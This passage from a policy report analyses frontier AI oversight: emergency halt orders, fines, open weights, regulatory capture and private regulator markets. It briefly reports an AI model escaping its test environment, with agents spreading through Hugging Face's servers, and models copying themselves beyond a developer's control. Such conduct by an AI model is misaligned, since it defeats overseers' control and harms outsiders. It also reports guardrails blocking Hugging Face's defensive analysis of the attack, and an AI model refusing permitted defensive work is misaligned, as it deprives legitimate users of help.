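The FRONTIER Act would prevent some of this. The Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and show the developer the evidence at a hearing. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the new power as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still cite a different ground, such as foreign access to American technology.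 The rule would also do little about private requests, because a company that chooses to comply is unlikely to sue.

Its main weakness is the long wait for a judge. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination alone. A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Under these rules, an 18-day shutdown like the one in June could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

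Anthropic's draft avoids this by having a judge rule before a model is stopped, which risks delay. In an emergency, an American judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side. A contested case takes longer. Anthropic won a preliminary victory in its dispute with the Pentagon on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, less than four weeks after the Pentagon applied its label. Even that wait, though short for a lawsuit, would be long if a model were helping someone attack hospitals.

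A rough calculation shows when the delay matters more than the misuse. Suppose officials want to halt ten models and are right about six. Each unwarranted halt lasts 18 days unless a judge ends it. A judge takes five days to decide, always upholds a warranted halt, and rejects three of the four unwarranted ones. Let *M* be the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model in use for a day, and *C* the cost of halting a safe one for a day.

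| Who acts | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Officials alone | 72*C* |
| A judge first, after five days | 30*M* + 18*C* |
| Officials at once, with a judge's decision after five days | 33*C* |

Requiring a judge's approval first is better than letting officials act alone if *M* is less than 1.8 times *C*. Letting officials act at once and having a judge review the order within days is better still, unless *M* is less than half of *C*. In the middle row of the earlier licensing example, the expected harm from a dangerous model was $10 billion, and delaying a safe one for a year cost $200 million. If the harm is spread over a year, *M* is 50 times *C*, and the case for acting first is very strong.

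Officials who can act first may also be less careful. If they issued eight unwarranted orders instead of four, and the judge still rejected three-quarters of them, the third policy would cost 66*C*. Having the judge rule first, with the original four unwarranted orders, would then be better whenever *M* was below 1.6 times *C*. This threshold is still far below 50, so for models that might cause a catastrophe it seems right to let an official act immediately and give the developer a court hearing within about a week. The FRONTIER Act could do this if it let judges review provisional orders.

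Neither officials nor judges would have been quick enough to stop the July attack once it began, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. But OpenAI had its first warnings in May, so an official who had heard about them could have spent weeks in court and still stopped the training before the attack.

### When a fine deters

A regulator can fine a developer for a breach before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaches its duties, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure.

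If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

*q* × *F* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach. A firm with €50 billion of turnover risks at most €1.5 billion. If it has a one in five chance of being caught, its expected fine is €300 million, so the fine deters only breaches that gain it less than that. Suppose that skipping a required assessment would let the firm release a model two months early and earn an extra €400 million. It would do better to skip it, unless the chance of being caught was above about 27%.

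This assumes the firm keeps its €400 million after paying the fine. If the Commission also withdrew the model early enough to eliminate the gain, the firm would profit only if it wasn't caught. The condition would become *q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *G*, and the threshold would rise from €300 million to €375 million. But 3% is a maximum, and if the firm expected to pay half of it, the original threshold would fall to €150 million.

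The chance of being caught varies greatly between breaches. An official who asks for a document will certainly notice if the developer refuses to hand it over, so the same €1.5 billion fine would deter any gain up to that amount. A developer that hides a worrying test result is much less likely to be caught. Fines are therefore much better at making companies obey direct orders than at making them honest about things officials don't know to ask about. Inspectors who raised the chance of discovery from one in five to two in five would deter as much as doubling the maximum fine to 6% of turnover.

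The FRONTIER Act would impose a fine of up to $10 million for each violation of an emergency order, with each day counted separately. A firm with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If the halted model brought in a fifth of that, ignoring the order would earn the firm about $27 million a day before costs, which could exceed the fine. The bill would also require a court to order compliance once the government had shown a violation, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

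The threat of prison can change executives' decisions because a company cannot serve the sentence for them. The proposed ban on superintelligence would allow sentences of up to 20 years. Crowell & Moring also mention a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would set criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Threatening junior staff could backfire if it makes engineers afraid to report mistakes. Reserving such penalties for people who knowingly defy an order is safer than applying them to everyone involved in an accident.

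Anthropic favours civil penalties that depend on global revenue and increase with repeated violations. Linking the fine to revenue stops it from becoming trivial as a company grows, a problem with the $1 million fines in American state laws. Increasing it for repeat offenders makes sense when the rules are new and a first breach may be an honest mistake, but it does not help if the first breach causes an irreversible disaster.

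### Once there are copies

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because customers used Fable and Mythos through its own systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot do the same. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model on their own computers, whatever the developer does.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order halting a model would also cover modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knew about the order and acted with them. A hosting company helping the developer distribute the model might have to stop. A stranger who had downloaded it months earlier and was working alone probably would not, and a foreign company that had copied it could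 ignore the order.

The EU's power to recall a model has a similar limit, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it and make a thousand copies. A car owner who ignores a recall still has only one unrepaired car. The R Street Institute argues that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can track by serial number, and that software has no equivalent.

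Stopping a model late can still do some good. Removing the files from popular websites makes the model harder to find, and large cloud companies can refuse to run it. These steps would stop casual users, but the remaining copies would tend to belong to the people most determined to keep them. If the danger is that the model helps with cyberattacks, officials may achieve more by warning the owners of vulnerable systems and helping them with repairs.

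Theft leaves officials in much the same position, except that they may not know who has the copy. An escape could be worse. Both American proposals allow a halt when a model might evade its developer's control, but if the model had already copied itself to other people's computers, a halt order would stop only the copies the developer still ran. For these dangers, officials have to issue the order while the developer still has the only copy, when they have less evidence to show a judge.

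## How oversight can protect large developers from competition

Complying with an oversight body burdens developers, whether the body asks for documents, sends in auditors or requires permission before a release. If this burden is harder for small developers to bear than for large ones, oversight can reduce competition and give the remaining companies more market power.

### Why compliance is harder for a small company

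Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it hardly depends on how much a company sells. A developer needs lawyers, a written safety framework and an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $10 million a year, they take up 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one. The smaller company might have to cut its research by a tenth to pay for them.

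Waiting for approval also hurts a newcomer more than a large developer. Suppose a large developer earns $100 million a month from its current model and expects a new one to raise this to $120 million. A newcomer has nothing on sale and expects its first model to earn $20 million a month. A 90-day review costs each of them $60 million in lost revenue. But the large developer still takes in $300 million during the review, and the newcomer can't take its customers in that time. If the newcomer spends $15 million a month and has $60 million in the bank, it uses up three-quarters of its money during the review. A 30-day review would use up a quarter.

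Rules can also make existing companies' practices a condition of entering the market. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies admit outside evaluators as Anthropic does, with "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). An opinion article in The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. That figure may be wrong. If it is right, and a law made every developer buy the same service, a company with $500 million of annual revenue would have to spend 40% of it on evaluation. A rule that specified only what evaluators must be able to find out would let a smaller company look for a cheaper way to comply.

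### Thresholds and the cliff beside them

The simplest remedy is to exempt small companies, as the three state laws mostly do below $500 million of annual revenue. With that threshold, a fixed cost of $10 million would be at most 2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

However, a threshold can discourage developers from growing past it. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit before paying for compliance. At $500 million of revenue, it earns $100 million and is still exempt. Just above that, it has to pay the $10 million compliance cost, and its profit does not return to $100 million until its revenue reaches $550 million. A developer that expects its revenue to end up between those two figures would make more profit by stopping at $500 million.

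Legislators could phase in the required spending instead of imposing it all at once. If it began at zero and rose by 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, reaching the full $10 million at $600 million, a company's revenue would always grow by more than its required spending. A company that had just crossed the threshold might face an audit every three years at first and every year later.

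The revenue cliff probably matters little for the companies most likely to reach the frontier, because they grow fast. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. A company whose revenue grows sevenfold in a year would go from $500 million to $550 million in less than three weeks.

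A sharp threshold based on computing power is more of a problem for safety than for competition. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by a tenth, avoid a law that applies from 10²⁶, and release a model that is almost as capable.

Revenue can also be a poor guide to size, since a company may spend billions on research before it sells anything. Anthropic's June framework tries to address this by counting research spending as well. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would have the government review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do. A capability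 threshold would be harder to evade, but a small developer might not know whether the law covered its model until somebody had tested it.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Nobody has yet measured how much frontier AI laws affect competition, because the first of them took effect only this year, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a useful case because it applied to both large and small companies.

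In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for jobs such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%.

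Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, although advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely, remained 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they had stopped worrying about enforcement. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years before the law, and the study had no clean control group to show what would have happened without it.

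The vendors in this study were harmed by losing customers, not by fixed costs. Websites may have left because they thought a large vendor was less likely to get them into legal trouble. The same could easily happen in AI, where a bank choosing between two models of similar quality may prefer the one whose developer has published an audit. Exempting a small developer from audits would then save it money but could lose it the bank's business, unless it could volunteer for a cheaper audit.

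A second study found much larger effects, but its evidence is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. When GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps were worth launching. Using an economic model, the study estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

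A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017, Google had announced that it would remove apps that developers had not kept up to date. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18% of the revenue on Google's store, so it would be surprising if a European law had driven out a third of the apps.

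These objections to the headline figures are strong, but they weaken Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers less. One in seven developers reported removing an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had developed. So the law probably did keep some apps off the market, though perhaps far fewer than a third.

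Neither estimate applies directly to frontier AI. A company that can pay for a frontier training run will not give up over a compliance cost that would stop a small app developer. The app study is a better guide to what might happen if lawmakers extended frontier rules to the thousands of businesses that build products on top of the models.

### What happened to makers of medical devices

Medical devices provide better evidence about approval. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of device with the companies that followed. The first company's approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that regulators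 instead favoured early entrants.

The length of the wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which draws on Stern's work, attributes the length partly to guidance that regulators publish after dealing with the first device and that later applicants can use.

If AI approval worked in the same way, the companies at the frontier would be the first to wait, and smaller competitors would benefit from what the regulator had learnt, which would put large developers at a disadvantage. But a small company whose model was the first of its kind would also have to wait, and would be least able to withstand the extra seven months. Devices are probably a closer comparison than drugs. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that Stern considers drugs a relatively homogeneous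 category with decades of regulation behind it, and AI models are neither homogeneous nor long regulated.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Makers of the riskiest, in Class III, have to run clinical trials, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices only have to show that their device is similar to one already on the market, which costs about $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Makers of Class I devices do little more than register.

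When the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II, the number of entrants with no previously approved device rose tenfold compared with control groups of similar devices, while entry by companies that already had an approved device of another type rose fourfold. Small firms and those with little experience of regulation increased their innovation the most. A move from Class II to Class I tripled the number of new entrants, and the prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 25%.

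This is the clearest sign in these studies that approval protects established firms. Rogers also found no significant rise in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices. After devices moved to Class I, harmful incidents became less common, perhaps because manufacturers lost the legal protection that came with FDA clearance and had to worry more about lawsuits. The drop was largest among large firms, which cannot escape a big claim by going bankrupt.

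The finding about safety is the least likely to apply to frontier AI. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices that doctors had used for years, and it had records of how often those devices hurt people. A new frontier model has no such record, and the worst harm it could cause would exceed what any developer could pay in damages. The finding about entry is more relevant. It suggests that an AI approval system should have a regular process for moving familiar kinds of model into a class with lighter requirements, because otherwise newcomers will keep paying for precautions that are no longer needed.

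Testing can also help newcomers by giving buyers a reason to trust them. Grennan and Town, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the rules for medical devices in Europe and the United States. They estimate that without the information from required tests, buyers would find devices so risky that the market would shut down. In their model, American requirements were close to the best level, and Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. Similarly, a demanding public test might be the quickest way for an unknown AI developer to persuade a hospital to try its model.

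### The charge against the large developers

Several critics say that large AI developers want regulation because it would hold back their rivals. David Sacks has made this charge most often. In October 2025, while still the White House's AI adviser, he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in America. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such constraint.

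Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's September proposal the latest of several efforts by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. He objects mainly to who would write the rules. He accepts that the risks are real and wants governments and the public to deal with them in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

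Either side's motives are hard to prove. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) cites Anthropic's stock market valuation of about $1.5 trillion as a reason for suspicion, while Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei believe what they say about the dangers. Both could be right, but even a sincere proposal can keep out competitors, so whether the rules would have that effect matters more than the motives behind them.

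Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that California's law exempts companies below its revenue threshold, and that the federal testing Anthropic supports would be stricter for the most capable models. He also said that Anthropic's preferred version of limits on pace would apply only to the very best models and let others catch up.

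This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would crush start-ups. It would help less with a company that hopes to overtake Anthropic, because that company would face the same limits as soon as it caught up. In November Amodei suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A rule like that would narrow the leaders' advantage but also make it harder for anyone to pass them.

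Exempting small firms does not rule out a cartel among large ones. The American Conservative cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Great Depression that trade associations keep prices high. His plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees.

Another reply is that compliance is a tiny part of a frontier developer's spending. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in published work. At the 2023 rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $130 million, so spending $10 million on compliance would add 8% to the cost of a single run. The same amount would be 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget. Paperwork costs, even if small, don't include the cost of delay, which could be much larger.

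Defenders of regulation also argue that the AI industry would be concentrated even without it. Amodei says the technology tends to concentrate power because better models need so much computing power. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* also says that the economics of development favour incumbents, which can use their control of computing infrastructure, data and distribution against rivals. Some economists call AI a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They reason that training a model is expensive while answering one more question is cheap, and that a company with more users collects more data to improve its next model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

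High computing costs explain why there are few frontier developers, but losing one would still do harm. If regulation drove out one of five equal firms, each survivor's share would rise from 20% to 25%, whereas losing one of a hundred would hardly benefit the rest. Kahn compares AI with San Francisco's restaurants, which face more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic yet number more than 3,000. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a city with that many restaurants can lose a few with little effect on competition.

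Townhall's suggestion to rely on liability is more practical. Liability grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit costs about the same for every firm. Relying on liability would burden small firms less, but liability also deters them least from the largest risks.

### Developers that publish their models

Oversight rules may put a developer that publishes its model's weights at a disadvantage, whatever its size. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most exposed to the rules that Anthropic wants, because of its open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could afford any audit. But it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, and an exemption for small companies would not help it.

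| Condition | Developer that runs the model on its own systems | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a test before release | Can comply | Can comply, but the test should allow for users removing the safeguards |
| Serve only approved customers | Can comply | Cannot control who has a copy |
| Report misuse | Can watch its own systems | Learns only what others tell it |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Can change it for every user | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to use |
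| Withdraw the model | Can do so within hours | Cannot |

A law can exclude open models without mentioning them. Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as quoted by Willison, and Amodei wants rules that leave room for them. Yet Anthropic's June framework would let a government agency pull a dangerous model from use. If lawmakers required developers to be able to withdraw any model they release, no developer could publish a model's weights, because published weights cannot be recalled.

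Whether that would be unfair depends on how much harm the model could do. If it could help someone build a biological weapon, there is good reason to treat it differently because nobody can recall it, even if closed developers profit. For a model that can do little harm, the same condition would just remove a competitor. To avoid this, an overseer could test open models more strictly before release and drop the conditions they cannot meet. Amodei supports testing open models as they approach the frontier.

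Even a short extra delay would have some effect on competition. Townhall puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a 90-day review that applied only to open models would widen the gap to about seven months.

Open models can also be useful for defence. The American Conservative reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse what the agents had done, because the models' guardrails blocked questions about hacking. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. An American law would do little to stop Chinese developers from publishing such models, so if the law set a condition that Meta could not meet, many of Meta's users might switch to GLM or DeepSeek rather than to Anthropic.

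## One regulator or several competing ones

Most of the powers described so far would go to a single public agency. Some proposals would instead have several private regulators compete for developers' business, or give oversight to one private body that the industry funds.

A single regulator lets developers prepare one set of evidence to one standard and lets the few people who can test frontier models work together. It also prevents a developer that fails from taking the same model to a more lenient office. But its mistakes affect every developer, and officials may be slow to notice a bad test because nobody has tried a different one on similar models. A single regulator is also easy to pressure, since a company or a president who wants a favour has to win over only one office.

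Whether several regulators would do better than one depends on how the rules combine their decisions. Suppose each of three regulators wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| Approval from any one of the three is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
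| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Letting developers apply to three regulators and release a model if any one approves it nearly triples the share of dangerous models that get through, compared with a single regulator. Requiring approval from two of the three reduces both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, but it needs three teams of scarce experts. The improvement would be smaller if the regulators tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all use similar tests.

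### Private regulators under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes competing regulators licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and have been leaving the details to private standards organisations, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. They object to these committees deciding what counts as unfair discrimination, because that is a political question. The arrangement might be fine for screw threads or steam boilers, where everyone agrees on the goal, such as preventing boiler explosions. The public also cannot easily check the committees' work. Hadfield and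 Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

A regulatory market would divide the work differently:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or as a general principle.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
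3. It requires developers to hire a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would license the testing companies. At first the group might ask only whether a company's methods gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins, and it would make the criteria more specific as it learnt more. The testing companies would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper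 and better tests, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government department would do the same.

In this system, private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence guarantees the level of protection. That works if the government can measure protection. It can measure car safety by counting accidents, but the worst AI accidents are too rare for that. Suppose developers under a careful regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a careless one have a 2% chance. There is about a 74% chance that neither group causes one in ten years, in which case the two regulators' records would look the same. The government would have to judge their methods instead, perhaps by planting faults for the regulators to find. Hadfield and Clark accept that this takes technical expertise, so their proposal reduces the problem of officials knowing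 too little but doesn't remove it.

Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. If five developers share three private regulators, at least one regulator has only one client, and a strict decision could cost it all its frontier income. Hadfield and Clark want enough customers to support several regulators, and would consider limiting each regulator's market share. They also expect private regulators to work internationally, licensed by each country whose requirements they meet. A developer could then use one regulator in several countries even if their governments disagreed about the rules. But working internationally would bring regulators few new frontier clients, because the same few companies build the leading models sold in all those countries.

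### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies. Each body would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose to join one. The body would audit its members every year and certify those that meet its standards. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies.

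In return, victims cannot sue a certified developer under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, when a customer misuses its model. Ball compares AI with the telephone. People who lose money to phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer should not be liable for everything its customers do with a general-purpose intelligence.

A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it from a member that breaks the standards. The protection also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and harms outsiders, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face.

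The danger is that developers will join whichever body has the weakest requirements. Ball's main safeguard is that all of a body's members, even those that did nothing wrong, lose their legal protection if the commission revokes the body's licence for negligence. Suppose a lax body would save a developer $5 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $100 million. The developer should then avoid the lax body if it thinks the annual chance of revocation is above 5%.

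Ball calls revoking a body's licence a blunt instrument, and a commission might well hesitate to use it. If four of the five leading developers had joined the same lax body, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once. The developers would know the commission was reluctant, so the threat is least believable when most of the industry has chosen the lax body. Limiting each body's market share, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would help.

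A start-up with few assets also gains little from legal protection, so it may not join even though its model could be just as dangerous. Ball suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage. Above that level, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection might end altogether. Ending it would preserve some deterrence against large accidents, except where the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

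Ball would let the private bodies write their own standards because he wants to find out which approach works. He would set stricter rules to keep them independent of the industry. His suggestions include making their staff sell shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

### A single private regulator

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is an example. It can fine or expel its members, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so they cannot choose another regulator. FINRA can pay market salaries more easily than a government department can, but it has no direct competitor against which to judge its rules.

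The standards body that Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026 would work similarly. It would test models in the 30 days before release. The tests would be voluntary at first, but once they had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and universities whose models were not at the frontier would be exempt. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, independent members would hold a majority on the board, which would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

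ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that affect national security. This would give it access to classified knowledge that a private company could not easily get.

The change from voluntary to compulsory testing is larger than Hassabis's word for it, "formalisation", might suggest. The body would go from running a shared testing service to licensing models, with its income coming from the companies applying for licences. An independent board majority and the separation of functions that Nguyen and colleagues proposed would help, but the body would still depend on developers for money and on their staff for much of its expertise.

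The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all companies the plan would cover, endorsed it within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, though Elon Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Neither ITPro nor TechCentral found an explanation of how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Hassabis could threaten to exclude them from the American market, but that would have little effect on a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

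Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026, but by December no such body seems to have started work. Under the White House accord of September, each company instead brings in its own auditor or evaluator, so developers can shop around, and the government does not license the auditors they choose.

### What California enacted

California has come closest to creating a market in private overseers, but its law changed a great deal from the first version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that version would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified models civil immunity. This resembled Ball's scheme. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the source of the bill was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow.

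The legislature gradually removed most of this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version in which certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. A June 2026 version dealt with standards instead. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would write both minimum and more demanding standards for AI audits. The bill no longer included the commission when the governor signed it on 9 September.

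The signed text, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks and can manage conflicts of interest. Verification organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example if it misled the state or had poor cybersecurity.

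Developers do not have to hire these organisations. A court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit, but the audit does not settle the case. A careful developer therefore gains something from an audit, though much less than Ball would have offered, and victims keep their right to sue. The organisations must report annually on their methods and on changes in their funding, but not on what they found at particular companies, so outsiders will be able to compare their methods more easily than their results.

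AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, regulates auditors more firmly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover an audit that a company commissions only to keep its promise under the White House accord.

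A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who worked on the same subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe what it could not examine, and it must keep its evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry's website, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy several of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

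An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired could therefore apply the day after the audit ends.

The two laws control who may call themselves auditors, but they create little demand for audits. California's frontier AI law does not require an audit, and the audited company receives the report. The two laws' effect will depend on whether customers, insurers or later laws require audits. If they do, California will already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

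### Paying for violations found

A private regulator also needs an incentive to look hard for problems. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study two ways a government could provide that incentive in a regulatory market. They use evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators tend to copy strategies that were profitable for others.

The more obvious way to pay a regulator is a bounty for each violation it finds. But developers may learn how thorough their regulator is and adjust. If they are careful under a thorough regulator and cut corners under a lax one, the thorough regulator finds no violations and earns nothing for having prevented them. Alternatively, the government can pay the regulator every time unless it discovers that the regulator missed a violation it should have found.

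A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. Thorough tests reveal any violation and cost the regulator $2 million more than superficial tests, which reveal none. The government's payment is $5 million. The table gives the regulator's gain, in millions of dollars, when the developer adjusts its behaviour in this way and the government eventually discovers every missed violation.

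| When the government pays | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the regulator finds a violation | −2 | 0 |
| Unless the regulator misses a violation | 3 | 0 |

A regulator loses money by being thorough under the bounty. Under the alternative, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because there is nothing to miss, and a lax one loses it.

In practice, the government will discover only some of the missed violations. If *q* is the chance that it discovers one, *R* is the payment and *c* is the extra cost of thorough tests, the regulator does better to be thorough when

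*q* × *R* > *c*.

With these numbers, *q* has to be above 40%. A government that could recheck only one audit in ten would have to raise the payment above $20 million. Alternatively, it could keep the payment at $5 million and require a deposit of more than $15 million from the regulator. The regulator would lose both the deposit and the payment if it missed a violation.

Neither method works in every case. A bounty works well against a developer that breaks the rules regardless of what its regulator does. But if developers are always careful, a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one under either method, because there are no violations to miss and it saves the cost of the tests. Regulators might then become lax during a long period of good behaviour, until a developer noticed and took advantage.

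In Hadfield and Clark's market and Ball's scheme, losing a licence would serve much the same purpose as losing the payment. Either way, the government needs some inspectors of its own. It needs fewer than it would to inspect every model itself, but they have to be skilled enough to find what a specialised private regulator missed.

### Who pays the checker

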